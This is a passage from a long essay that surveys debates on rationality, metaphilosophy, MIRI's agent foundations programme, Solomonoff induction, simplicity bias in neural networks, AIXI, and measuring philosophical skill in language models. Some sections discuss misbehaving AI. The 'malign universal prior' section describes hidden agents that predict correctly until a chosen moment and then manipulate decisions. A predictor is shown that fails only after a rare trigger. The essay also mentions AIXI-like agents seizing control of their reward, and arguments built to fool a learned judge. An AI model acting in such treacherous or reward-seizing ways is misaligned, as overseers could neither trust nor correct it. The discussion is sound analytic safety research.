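Demski accepted that rationality is probably more like fitness than momentum, but denied that this matters much. Biologists can't calculate a given animal's fitness, yet they have the theory of evolution, and he wanted an equivalent theory for agents. A commenter who works on agent foundations went further and denied that any true rationality or decision theory exists in the world, but thought that being confused about agents was reason enough to study them.

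Rohin Shah, another participant, doubted that a theory of that kind would be precise enough to use. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the underlying circuits because the addition practically always works. People can build many layers on an abstraction this reliable. A rougher theory supports only conclusions close to it, as when doctors infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. Shah thought that real AI systems were at least two layers away from anything MIRI's theories described. Demski answered that a safety argument doesn't need precise predictions if it rests on a few assumptions that are each very likely. Computer security works this way, since a good defence doesn't depend on an exact model of the attacker. *Something like realism about rationality* points out that Ngo questioned whether the theory exists, while Shah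 questioned whether it would help.

After reading Demski's criticism, Ngo restated his view in terms of limits. He argued that one animal can be fitter than another although "perfect fitness" makes no sense, and one mind can be more intelligent than another although there may be no perfect rationality. This is a better version of the objection, but it applies only partly to prediction. Given a universal machine, Solomonoff's theorems identify the limit and establish in what sense no computable predictor does much better, whereas nobody has a comparable theorem about a perfect philosopher.

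Ngo later wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held a view very close to the realism he had criticized. He also thought that people should treat ethics and sociology much more like physics.

### Computation as a precedent

A theorist can sometimes find the right formal concept mainly by thinking, and Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his own research this way. He wants to understand something in the real world, which distinguishes his work from pure mathematics, but unlike in ordinary science, he can't see what an experiment would add. His model is the theory of computation. Turing's 1936 paper was about a real phenomenon, but Altair doubts that Turing overcame any difficulty in it by running a test. Archimedes could not have written the paper, since nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine. Altair thinks that Charles Babbage's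 contemporaries could have, if they had believed that the world depended on it.

In the longest reply to Altair, a critic suggested that computation may be a one-off. The critic argued that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger number that didn't. Another commenter listed other successes of thinking from first principles, such as Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an irregular crystal, and added that most experiments also lead nowhere, yet nobody concludes that experiments are useless. The critic answered that those ideas became reliable only because scientists then tested them.

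The critic's warning applies more strongly to philosophy. The two most encouraging precedents, computation and prediction, aren't independent, because Solomonoff defined his prior using Turing's machine. Treating them as two separate successes partly counts Turing's success twice. Testing is also the step philosophers find hardest.

### Whether philosophy is one kind of reasoning

Kosoy thinks a subject counts as philosophy until people agree on a standard of success for it, and therefore doubts that philosophy is a natural category. Subjects may lack such a standard for different reasons, which may be partly accidental.

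Members of a category defined by what they lack need not have anything else in common. Unsolved crimes, for example, probably can't all be solved by one method, because one case needs a witness and another needs a chemist. One commenter in a 2025 discussion sorted philosophical problems into similarly varied groups. Some have a solution that people find unsatisfying, such as a proof that no general answer is possible. Others, such as what counts as art, depend on a definition that people are free to choose. Others have been solved to general satisfaction. A formula that handled the first group would not obviously help with the second.

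Dai similarly defines philosophy as dealing with questions that lack an established method. But he leaves open whether these questions have anything else in common, and regards finding out as one of the tasks of metaphilosophy. More ambitious tasks are to find explicit methods for some philosophical problems and, eventually, for all of them. He concedes that finding methods for all of them may be impossible, but he is hopeful because people already seem to have a slow, general method.

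Dai and Kosoy may be looking for unity in different places, one in the problems of philosophy and the other in the ability people use to work on them. People could use the same mental ability on problems that have nothing in common, much as the same hands can tie a knot or play the piano. A description of that ability would still be a theory of philosophy. But in 2010 Dai and his readers failed to settle whether such an ability exists.

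### How anyone would keep score

Forecasters share a method for scoring predictions. Two forecasters who disagree observe the same weather, and if each gives some weight to the other's model, the evidence will tend to bring their forecasts closer together.

Zhu proposed that philosophical theories fit intuitions as scientific hypotheses fit data. In the discussion under *My take on agent foundations*, he gave von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as an example. The data are conditions that rational preferences ought to meet, and the hypothesis that fits them is that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. Zhu thought such progress was as objective as progress in science. He admitted that philosophers agree much less about what the data are than scientists do, but attributed this mostly to confusion. He suspected that a sufficiently rational machine would find philosophy no more baffling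 than any other science, and couldn't easily imagine it getting confused about theology.

Another commenter instead attributed the disagreement to the lack of foundations that all philosophers accept, which lets anyone resist a theory by rejecting its assumptions. The commenter said philosophers lack such foundations because they are left with the foundational questions that people in other disciplines can't settle.

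Dai asked Zhu where good intuitions come from, and the question is hard to answer on either account. A scientist whose two thermometers disagree can test both in boiling water. When two people disagree about whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, each can consult further intuitions, but those are open to the same doubt. Suppose one theory fits nine of Ann's ten intuitions and four of Ben's, while a rival fits four of Ann's and nine of Ben's. More careful theorizing won't make them agree, because they are judging the theories by different intuitions. They could pool their intuitions and count each one equally, but that is already a philosophical position about whose judgement deserves weight.

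The commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* who expected to learn philosophy by building a company thought practical results could be used to score philosophy. Physicists build particle accelerators to get evidence about fundamental questions, and the commenter thought philosophers need to do something equally demanding, such as founding institutions or persuading people. In this view, good philosophy "should make you stronger", and anyone who really solved metaphilosophy could do remarkable things, such as create new sciences very quickly.

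This test would catch some errors, because a person who reasons badly about evidence will probably run a company badly. It is much less useful for ethics, since a cruel person may build an institution that lasts for centuries. A participant in the 2025 discussion said that AI systems wouldn't get far if they decided that 2 + 2 = 5, but that nothing in nature would stop them from adopting a terrible moral creed.

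Measuring outcomes in dollars doesn't always settle a philosophical dispute. In *Newcomb's problem*, a highly reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box, and has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open box. People who take only the closed box (one-boxers) almost always end up richer. People who take both (two-boxers) argue that the money is already in place, so taking both must bring $1,000 more than taking one. One commenter was astonished that someone could admit that one-boxers end up with more money and still recommend taking both boxes. Another replied that two-boxers have always known this, because it is clear from the statement of the problem. Two-boxers accept the result but don't think that average winnings measure whether a choice was rational.

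Another hope is that people could recognise a good answer even if they could never have found it. Checking is often easier than finding, as with a completed crossword, but someone gave the best move in a chess position as an exception. In a position with 30 legal moves, anyone who could reliably tell whether a given move is the best could find the best one with at most 30 checks, so checking can't be much easier than finding. The same may be true of philosophical arguments if Dai is right to compare philosophy to a debate with no last round. The person who had raised the hope was not persuaded, and asked for an example of existing knowledge that is no easier to verify now than it was to acquire.

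### If there is no correct metaphilosophy

The commenter who wanted philosophers to build institutions had also suggested that philosophy may have no correct method. The commenter contrasted philosophy with computation, where there turned out to be something deep to find.

That contrast suggests that agreement between very different definitions of philosophical reasoning would be evidence for a correct metaphilosophy. In 1936 Church and Turing gave very different definitions of what can be computed, and Turing showed that they pick out the same functions. This agreement is a large part of why mathematicians believe that the concept is not arbitrary. The existing sketches of philosophical reasoning are a machine that keeps editing its answer, a market that nobody can exploit, a translation of private intuitions, and a search for independent concepts. No one has proved that any two of them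 lead to the same conclusions.

When asked what "good philosophy" could mean without a correct method, the commenter compared it to algorithms for training neural networks. Some do better than others on the problems people care about, but none is best for everything. A critic replied that nobody can say which problems people care about without relying on some philosophical view. The commenter was happy to call the choice arbitrary.

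Another reader of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* thought that the lack of a correct method would make metaphilosophy harder to leave to AI. People can leave a question with a right answer to a more intelligent machine, since any competent solver should reach the same answer. But if there is no correct way of reasoning, two equally competent machines could settle on different ones, depending on how people happened to build them. People would have to choose first, and this reader didn't think research on making AI follow its users' intentions covered that choice. The original commenter called this position reasonable, but thought that the best way to pursue it was to improve global coordination, and that gaining more time came first.

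Even in such a world, someone could write an exact formula for a way of doing philosophy, just as one can specify a programming language exactly, but adopting it would be a choice, not a discovery. Solomonoff induction also requires choosing a universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much that choice matters. Nobody has a similar theorem that limits how far two methods of philosophy can diverge.

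### Williamson and Dai on whether philosophy is exceptional

The philosopher Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most people, including most philosophers, believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarizes his view. He holds that philosophy, like mathematics, is a science but not a natural science. It differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and its methods are not starkly different from theirs. It studies the world rather than our words, so philosophers study knowledge itself, just as ornithologists study birds and not the concept of a bird. It advances through small contributions from thousands of people, only some of them brilliant.

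Williamson usually argues for this by taking a supposed difference between philosophy and science and replying that it misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes science or is minor. A commenter proposed a difference that he might find harder to dismiss. Geometers can define a point and move on, whereas philosophers have to ask how people form categories at all, and must use categories to do it. The post's author replied that this is a difference of degree, because every science uses concepts that might be misleading. In an earlier discussion of the same list, a critic replaced "philosophy" with "religion" and found that nearly all the claims sounded just as good. That is a fair warning about the list, but its author pointed out that the list summarized Williamson's conclusions, not his arguments.

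Dai challenges this view by comparing philosophy with science, which has Solomonoff induction, and mathematics, which has logic and set theory. Both formalizations are far from perfect, but he sees "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy". He asks why, if philosophy is one more science, people understand its nature so much less well. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. A version written six months earlier leaned towards Williamson.

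Logicians formalized proof without a theory of consciousness, even though mathematicians think when they prove things. This counts against one reply to Dai, which is that philosophy is a form of thinking and nobody can formalize thinking without first understanding consciousness.

A better answer is that the comparison is partly unfair. Solomonoff was responding to a question about induction that philosophers had argued over since Hume, but his theory now counts as science. If a problem stops being philosophy once someone formalizes it, philosophy will always seem to have no formalizations. The timing isn't strong evidence against Williamson either. Newton published his *Principia* in 1687, more than 270 years before Solomonoff presented his theory, so a science can flourish for centuries before anyone formalizes its reasoning.

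Dai's examples also leave out most of what scientists and mathematicians do. Set theory settles whether a proof is valid, but not which theorem to attempt or how to find the proof. Solomonoff induction scores hypotheses, but a scientist would still have to invent them. Both supply a standard of correctness. Philosophy's lack of one is compatible with much of what Williamson says about how philosophers work. Philosophers could read, argue, build models and publish small advances as other researchers do, and still have no equivalent of a valid proof or a successful forecast.

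If Williamson is right, the search for a special formula for philosophy is probably a mistake. A general theory of inquiry would cover philosophy too, and it would be natural to extend the theories we have, for example to explain how researchers form new concepts. If Dai is right, philosophy needs its own theory, and success with prediction is only weak evidence that one exists. Whoever found it would also have to defend their standard of good philosophy by philosophical argument.

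## What deep learning did to the standing of universal induction

While alignment researchers debated whether good reasoning has a formula, engineers used deep learning to build capable systems without specifying how those systems should reason. A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure gradually changes them until the network's outputs score well on examples.

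The success of deep learning changed the standing of Solomonoff's theory. Fewer researchers expected anyone to derive a safe AI from the theory. But some theorists began to use it to describe what training produces, and it also became a model of how a powerful predictor could be dangerous.

### Prosaic alignment

In 2016 Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the reflective oracle, urged alignment researchers to plan for what he called *prosaic AGI*, a system that can replicate human behaviour without its builders having learned anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of such a system at more than 10%, partly because learning algorithms with enough data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think.

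Christiano worried about reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn more of some reward. Designers could easily compute a company's profit and train a system to increase it, but they had no way to turn "do what the shareholders would want" into a reward. He thought researchers could start on this problem at once, since they could already write code that might become very capable with enough computing power.

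Researchers didn't know which network designs would win, but he argued that this uncertainty reduces their productivity by only a limited amount. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, and each design needs a completely different solution, then researchers who work on the most likely design now have the same 25% chance of doing useful work. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make them at most four times as productive.

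Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that a claim of impossibility has to cover every solution anyone might think of, and that nobody had argued for this one nearly that rigorously. If it were true, he thought it would be worth establishing, because people would then have to rely on coordination to avoid building such systems. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* gives another reason for his relative optimism: many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible, so a problem that nobody has proved impossible has a reasonable chance of being easy.

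MIRI considered this possibility in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year that presented a research agenda for advanced AI systems that share many qualities with present-day machine learning. But Muehlhauser had described work that moves from philosophy to mathematics to engineering, and prosaic alignment reversed that order. The engineering came first, and researchers then had to find out what they had built.

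The strongest systems since then have come from the prosaic route. Developers first train a network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to shape its behaviour. This supports Christiano's forecast about how capable AI would arrive, but it doesn't settle his disagreement with MIRI about whether people can align such AI.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the newer research had "largely failed". Nate Soares said it had sought practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on machine learning based on gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also thought the work was going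 too slowly, given how soon he expected very capable AI.

The project that failed was a rival to deep learning and not the older theoretical programme of agent foundations, though people sometimes cite this announcement as the end of that programme. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the infra-Bayesianism of Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. Infra-Bayesianism models a reasoner whose hypotheses may not include the true environment.

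The theoretical programme lost its institutional base a few years later, when MIRI explained in a strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had been more receptive to warnings about extinction. Most of its researchers gave forecasts in autumn 2023, and the median was nine years until artificial general intelligence. One member dissented in a note to the update, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed the new priority.

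In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it would part with the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. This is a judgement about how much time is left, and someone could reach it without finding any error in the theory. For example, someone who thinks a theory of embedded agents needs thirty years will stop funding it after deciding that only ten are left.

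One reader of MIRI's newsletter (2024) saw a tension between the decision and MIRI's wish for governments to halt AI development, since a halt is only useful if somebody does something with the extra time. An employee answered that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee thought it good that the research existed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of work for more than a month and had not yet secured funding. A new network set up to support several former staff received only small grants.

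Research on agent foundations has survived, but the field is smaller than its reputation suggests. Iliad, which organises conferences on the mathematics of alignment, planned for 150 to 200 people at its general meeting in August 2026. It planned for about 35 at a meeting on agent foundations alone, held at Carnegie Mellon University that March. Topics at the March meeting included decision theory, logical induction and how agents with limited computing power should behave.

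Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, have founded a non-profit called Sequent. The founders think current experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give anyone confidence in a superintelligent system before it is trained. Like MIRI before them, they want reasons for confidence that don't depend on trying the system and seeing what happens.

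### Networks trained on random programs

The other change began with the fact that Bayesian prediction can minimize average log loss, the quantity that language models learn to reduce on text. Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads and half from a fair coin, and the network cannot see which coin produced a sequence. A forecaster achieves the lowest average log loss by starting with even odds on the two coins and updating by Bayes' rule. After three heads, this forecaster gives the first coin a probability of 8/9 and heads on the next toss a probability of 17/18, or about 94%.

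A network that reaches the lowest possible penalty must therefore give 94% too. Its weights are fixed after training, so the updating has to happen in its calculations as it reads the sequence. For any collection of sources, a perfectly trained network makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian whose prior is the frequency of each source in the training data.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Learning Universal Predictors* that a network trained perfectly on the output of random programs for a universal Turing machine performs Solomonoff induction. In principle, one can generate the training data by feeding coin tosses to the machine and recording what it prints. But there are infinitely many programs and some never stop, so the team limited program length, the number of steps and output length. As all these limits rise, the distribution of the data approaches the universal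 prior.

Most random programs are dull, but the team found that drawing them from a different distribution raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137 in the small programming language they used. They proved that this preserves universality if the new distribution is computable, gives every possible beginning of a program a nonzero probability, and spreads that probability thinly enough over long programs. The resulting prior is then the same as the one some other universal machine defines.

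Solomonoff induction's predictions can't be computed, so networks can't be compared with it directly. The team therefore also tested networks on a narrower class of sources, for which an algorithm called Context Tree Weighting gives the optimal forecasts. In these sources, the probability of each bit depends on the last few bits, and the number that matter depends on their values. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits each, larger networks came closer to the optimum in every design the team tried. The largest Transformer (the design behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time) matched it. Large Transformers trained on the output of random programs also transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks.

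These results show that ordinary training can closely approximate Bayesian prediction over a rich class of sources. Extending this result to the universal prior relies on theorems that assume unlimited data, a network able to represent the ideal forecasts, and a training procedure able to find them. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

A commercial language model is even further from Solomonoff induction, because it learns from human writing. If it approximates a Bayesian mixture, its prior reflects how often people write recipes, court judgments and computer code, rather than how short the programs that would generate them are.

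### What happens when training is only nearly perfect

A real network falls a little short of the lowest possible penalty. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much of Solomonoff's guarantee survives this shortfall. They write w for the weight of a source in the ideal mixture and η for the network's extra log loss, in bits, over a whole sequence. The ideal predictor's total squared error on a source is at most about ln(1/w). For the imperfect one, they proved a limit of this form:

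$$\text{total squared error} \;\le\; 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The second term is small for common sources but very large for rare ones. Li and Teng also proved that this bound can be improved by at most a constant factor.

For example, a source might always print the same endless string of bits and have a weight of about one in a million in the ideal mixture. Some opening stretch of that string might also have a probability of about one in a million under the mixture. The ideal predictor could then be altered so that, after this opening, it gives each bit value a 50% probability for the next 10,000 steps. Each altered forecast adds at most one bit of log loss, but only one in a million sequences drawn from the mixture starts with this opening, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. This source, however, always produces the opening, so the altered predictor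 gets a squared error of ½ on each of the next 10,000 bits (a quarter for each of the two symbols), or 5,000 in all. The ideal predictor's total would be at most about 14.

Averaged over all sources according to their weights, the extra error is small, at most η times ln 2, or about 0.007 in this example. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can score very well on broad benchmarks and still fail badly in unusual situations. Their theorem shows that this pattern can occur even with excellent training, but not that real networks have it. The altered predictor was designed to fail on one source, and ordinary training may spread its errors more evenly.

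The same mathematics supports giving important tasks a larger share of the training data. If a family of tasks makes up one ten-thousandth of the data, the limit on the extra error contains a term of 10,000η. Raising the family's share to 5% reduces that term to 20η for the same quality of training. The choice of universal machine also matters more than it did for the ideal. If translating programs between two machines takes 10 bits, training with one machine's prior and testing with the other's can multiply the effect of η by up to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

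Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them. The work appeared this month, so other mathematicians have had little time to examine it. The work quantifies the weakness of approximations that Neth's dilemma had already shown.

### Simplicity bias

Most neural networks are not trained on the output of random programs, but they also tend to learn simple functions. This *simplicity bias* helps answer the old question of why learning works at all.

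The puzzle comes from the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Suppose a learner has to label each of the 128 strings of 7 bits "yes" or "no", and has seen the correct labels for 100 of them. The other 28 could have any of 2²⁸ combinations of labels. If all the combinations are equally likely, every method of guessing gets half of the 28 labels right on average, so no method is better than any other. Many people took the theorem to mean that each subject needs a learning method designed for it.

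In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that the no-free-lunch theorem has little bearing on real data, because almost all of the labellings it averages over look like noise and can barely be compressed. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 500 strings of n bits can be shortened by 10 bits or more. Real data sets often shrink far more than that. The team found that neural networks also favour compressible data. Language models gave higher probability to simpler sequences, even with random weights, and networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields.

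In a 2025 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues separated the network's contribution from the data's. They used small networks that classify strings of 7 bits, a task with 2¹²⁸ possible functions. Before any training, they set the weights at random many times and recorded which function resulted, which gave them a prior over functions. This prior strongly favoured simple functions. They then applied Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior by how well each function fits the training data, and could predict fairly accurately what networks would learn through ordinary training.

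The strength of the bias matters because complicated functions far outnumber simple ones. Ten extra bits of complexity allow about 1,000 times as many functions. If the prior gave every function equal probability, nearly all of the probability would go to complicated functions, which can fit the training data perfectly and still predict no better than chance elsewhere. In the networks the team studied, a function's probability fell with its complexity at about the rate needed to cancel this growth in number. When the team weakened the bias by starting the networks with larger random weights, the networks generalized worse.

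This resembles the universal prior, in which each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight. But program length doesn't measure what is simple for a network. A program of a few lines can run for a trillion steps before it prints a bit, whereas a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. Such a network therefore can't compute some patterns that are very simple by Solomonoff's measure. The experiments also need a measure of simplicity that a computer can calculate, such as how much a standard compression method shortens a string. Such a method would not shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them.

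A bias towards simplicity is also not a universal prior. Solomonoff's guarantees come from giving some weight to every computable source, which a finite network can't do. For any trained network, Putnam's construction still yields a computable sequence that the network never predicts better than chance. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Occam's razor is part of the reason networks generalize. Researchers can now measure this bias towards simplicity instead of assuming it.

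### The argument that the universal prior is malign

Solomonoff's theory also became a warning. Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior might be *malign*, meaning that agents with their own goals could gain control of its forecasts. Mark Xu restated the argument in 2020. The argument applies to someone who could actually run Solomonoff induction and uses its forecasts to make important decisions.

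1. The universal prior gives weight to every program, including programs that simulate whole universes. A universe may have simple laws, and so a short program, and still contain a great deal.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent beings evolve and gain control of a large part of their surroundings.
3. A program that simulates a universe prints a prediction only if it also specifies where in that universe to read off the bits. The beings can work out which places would be simplest to specify and take control of what happens there.
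4. They can also work out that reasoners in other universes may be using the universal prior to make decisions. By writing the right bits in those simple places, they can turn their universe into a hypothesis about another reasoner's data.
5. They first write correct predictions, so the hypothesis keeps its weight. When an important decision comes up, they write whatever bits would lead the reasoner to act as they wish.

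On this argument, such a hypothesis could outweigh one that describes our universe directly. A direct program for a camera's data must contain the laws of our universe and the camera's location in space and time. The rival must contain the laws of the other universe, the place where the beings write, and some allowance for the fact that they write about many reasoners. But the beings would concentrate on data that influences important decisions, so picking out our camera from the data they choose could take fewer bits than picking it out from all possible locations.

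Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 1,000 bits in both universes, locating the camera takes 300, and locating the beings' output takes 20. The beings' division of effort among possible targets adds another 200. The honest program is then 1,300 bits long and the rival 1,220, so the odds favour the rival by 2⁸⁰ to 1. Both predict everything correctly up to the important moment, so past data can't change these odds.

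Solomonoff's error bound still holds. If the honest source takes 1,300 bits to describe, the total squared error over an infinite future, counted on both symbols, is at most about 900. Each time the manipulators make a confident false prediction, their hypothesis is eliminated, and only a limited number of others can replace it. But the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur, and a few errors at moments the manipulators choose could do far more harm than thousands of random ones.

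A critic can question the numbers by arguing that if there is a short way to specify which data is important, an honest program could use it too. The reply is that the honest program would have to define "data that matters to a decision" in terms of physics, while the beings can find such data by thinking, which adds nothing to the length of their universe's program. Which of the two programs is shorter depends on the choice of universal machine and on quantities that nobody knows how to estimate.

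Another objection is that the beings may have no reason to bother. No one in our universe can run Solomonoff induction, so no decision here depends on it. The beings would also have to predict our data correctly for a long time, which might mean simulating much of our history, and rival groups of beings might want different outcomes. The argument still holds if even a tiny share of simple universes contains beings who think the effort worthwhile, because the amount of computing they do does not add to program length.

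That last point suggests a remedy. Suppose a prior penalizes a program for its length and adds one bit to the penalty each time the program's running time doubles. If simulating a universe full of scheming beings takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many steps as predicting the camera directly, the rival hypothesis is penalized by 100 more bits, which is enough to erase its lead with the numbers above. Any method that people can run has to limit computing time in some way. But the remedy also penalizes true explanations that take a long time to compute.

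For trained networks, the argument is at most an analogy, because no existing network contains a simulated universe of manipulators. But training does select among possible predictors by their results, and a long record of success doesn't reveal why a predictor succeeds. Li and Teng's altered predictor illustrates a similar point without hostile agents, since it performs almost ideally until a rare opening appears, then poorly for thousands of steps. Both arguments show that a good average score can't rule out such a system, though neither shows how likely training is to produce one.

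### Whether AIXI describes advanced AI

Hutter now helps to run AIXI Labs, a London non-profit devoted to the view that AIXI is still the right model of a superintelligent agent. The other two members of its core team are Cole Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar. It receives grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and other funders. It plans to study dangers and safeguards in variants of AIXI, then test its conclusions on agents built from language models. It does not plan to build approximations of AIXI, and says that, if anything, it would advise against training language models to be more like AIXI.

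The group first objects that textbook theories of reinforcement learning usually assume an agent can recover from any mistake. This makes the mathematics easier but leaves out irreversible disasters, which worry people most about superintelligence. AIXI's environments, by contrast, can contain traps an agent cannot escape. The group also argues that a theory restricted to provably efficient algorithms would be too narrow, since practical AI has always relied on methods that work well on typical problems without any guarantee for the worst ones.

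Its founders believe that agents which keep learning and plan far ahead will become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. They concede that this claim needs more rigor, and they list what they don't know, including how limits on computing affect the preference for simplicity and how to model agents that reason about improving themselves. Wyeth claims more modestly that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. He also reports that his earlier views about the limits of language models had not predicted events well.

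A critic who replied to AIXI Labs found it plausible that theorists can define a series of ever more powerful agents that approaches AIXI. But the critic saw little evidence that the systems companies actually train will follow such a path.

The critic's main argument is that reward plays a different role in AIXI than in engineering. In AIXI's formula, reward is the number that the agent maximizes, whereas an engineer uses it as a signal to bring about some behaviour and changes it if the behaviour is wrong. Earlier work on AIXI-like agents had concluded that, under certain conditions, they seize control of their reward whatever rewards their overseers choose. The critic didn't find this surprising, because those agents solve a problem in which the reward never had to communicate anything. Developers, by contrast, have settled on methods in which the signal works fairly well. Training on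 human text makes it easier to predict how a system will generalize, and short tasks make its behaviour easier to judge.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has similarly objected that reward changes a trained system but need not become its goal. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching red doors in a building where every red door is on the left. AIXI would consider the possibilities that it is rewarded for reaching red doors, for turning left, or for doing whatever makes the reward counter go up. A trained network may simply learn to turn left, which earns full reward in training even if the network doesn't represent reward at all. If trained systems are like this, someone who reasons from AIXI will worry about the wrong failures, such as a robot that tampers with its own reward counter, and may overlook a robot that turns left in a building where the red doors are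 elsewhere.

The objection is strong against treating AIXI as a description of present systems. It is weaker against using AIXI to study what happens as training rewards success over longer and longer tasks, because a system that models its own reward accurately will then sometimes do better than one that follows a habit. The critic suggested a fair test, which is to construct a series of agents that get steadily better at helping a person whose wishes they have to infer, followed by one that, like AIXI, stops responding to that person's signals. If theorists could do this, and the early agents resembled the systems that companies train, the case for AIXI as a model would be much stronger than it is now.

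AIXI Labs also makes a point that doesn't depend on AIXI. If scientists understood perfectly how networks generalize from their training, they could predict which of the many possible extensions of the data a given network would learn. Somebody would still have to decide which extension they want.

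## Philosophical skill learned by machines instead of specified in advance

Deciding how an AI should extend its training to unfamiliar cases is partly a philosophical task, so it would help if training also made the AI good at philosophy. When Dai described white-box and black-box designs in 2013, he expected builders to choose how their AI would do philosophy. Companies now train language models on large collections of text that include philosophy, and the models discuss free will or population ethics although nobody wrote a procedure for it. As with Dai's black box, the builders don't need to understand how philosophy works, but the model learns from what philosophers wrote instead of consulting a human mind.

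People interested in metaphilosophy had wanted to write an algorithm for philosophy. They now also had to ask how much philosophical skill a trained system had learned, and how anyone could tell.

### Proposing, evaluating and updating

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai considered whether machine learning could copy human philosophy from its observable record. To explain why this might fail, he divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

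- *Proposing*: people come up with new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and some kinds occur to them more often than others.
- *Evaluating*: they judge the ideas and arguments already on the table.
- *Updating*: what they have considered changes a hidden mental state, which alters how they propose and evaluate from then on.

A philosopher who believes that knowledge is justified true belief might read Gettier's counterexamples and give up the theory. She may also start looking for similar counterexamples elsewhere and become more suspicious of neat definitions. Her next paper will contain the new arguments, but the change in how she thinks that produced them won't be written down anywhere.

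Evaluating arguments seems like the easiest part to learn, because people can rate large numbers of them and a network can learn to predict the ratings. A standard search method could then look for the arguments the network rates highest. Dai thought this had some chance of working, but it leaves out how people propose ideas and how their standards develop. He thought both would be very hard or impossible to capture with machine learning, since examples of proposing ideas are scarce and nobody can observe the hidden state. He didn't see how anyone could be confident that leaving them out would be harmless in the long run.

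The search is risky even if the learned judge is good. Suppose one argument in 10,000 is worthless but happens to be worded so that the judge scores it above everything else. A random sample of 1,000 arguments has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, so the judge would probably pass an ordinary test. A search through a million candidates would find about 100 of these worthless arguments and choose one.

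Dai also saw no good way to check whether a copy of human philosophy was close enough. A commenter suggested building better and better models and comparing them with each other and with examples of human reasoning kept out of their training data. The models wouldn't have to give identical answers, as long as each found the others' answers acceptable. Dai replied that all the models might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems, and that nobody would test for this because nobody would yet know those classes existed.

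### What language models change

Dai wrote this in 2019, before large language models were in general use, and his point about proposals now needs qualifying. A single journal article may contain a thesis, five objections and a reply to each, so a network trained to predict such articles sees many ordinary proposals and has to learn what sort of objection tends to follow what sort of claim. New kinds of idea, such as updateless decision theory, are much rarer, and their published versions usually omit earlier failed attempts.

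The hidden state is also easier to infer than it was in Dai's model. To predict the rest of an argument well, a network has to work out something about what the argument's author believes and is likely to find convincing. Online discussions even record people changing their minds. A language model can also write out its reasoning and use it later in the same answer. The philosopher who read Gettier keeps her new suspicion for the rest of her life, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a lesson from one conversation affects the next only if somebody supplies it again as text or retrains the model.

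Some of what influences people in an argument may never be written down. Dai argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that morality is largely a status game, and that people seldom admit this because talking about status tends to lower their own. If he is right, a network trained on moral arguments learns from a record that systematically omits one of those influences.

The record also mixes good philosophy with bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that it is hard to predict which kind a finished model will produce. Later training to please users could make a model's judgement worse, and so could safety training if it discourages the model from questioning widely accepted ideas.

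### Measuring how well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues set out to measure skill on what they call *conceptual questions*. These have no answer anyone can look up and no accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by argument. This description is close to Dai's definition of philosophy.

Their solution is to grade arguments instead of conclusions, because nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true. If Alice defends utilitarianism without mentioning infinite populations, Bob can sensibly object by asking how it would handle infinite amounts of happiness. If she has limited her claim to finite cases, the same objection is nearly irrelevant. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree on both points.

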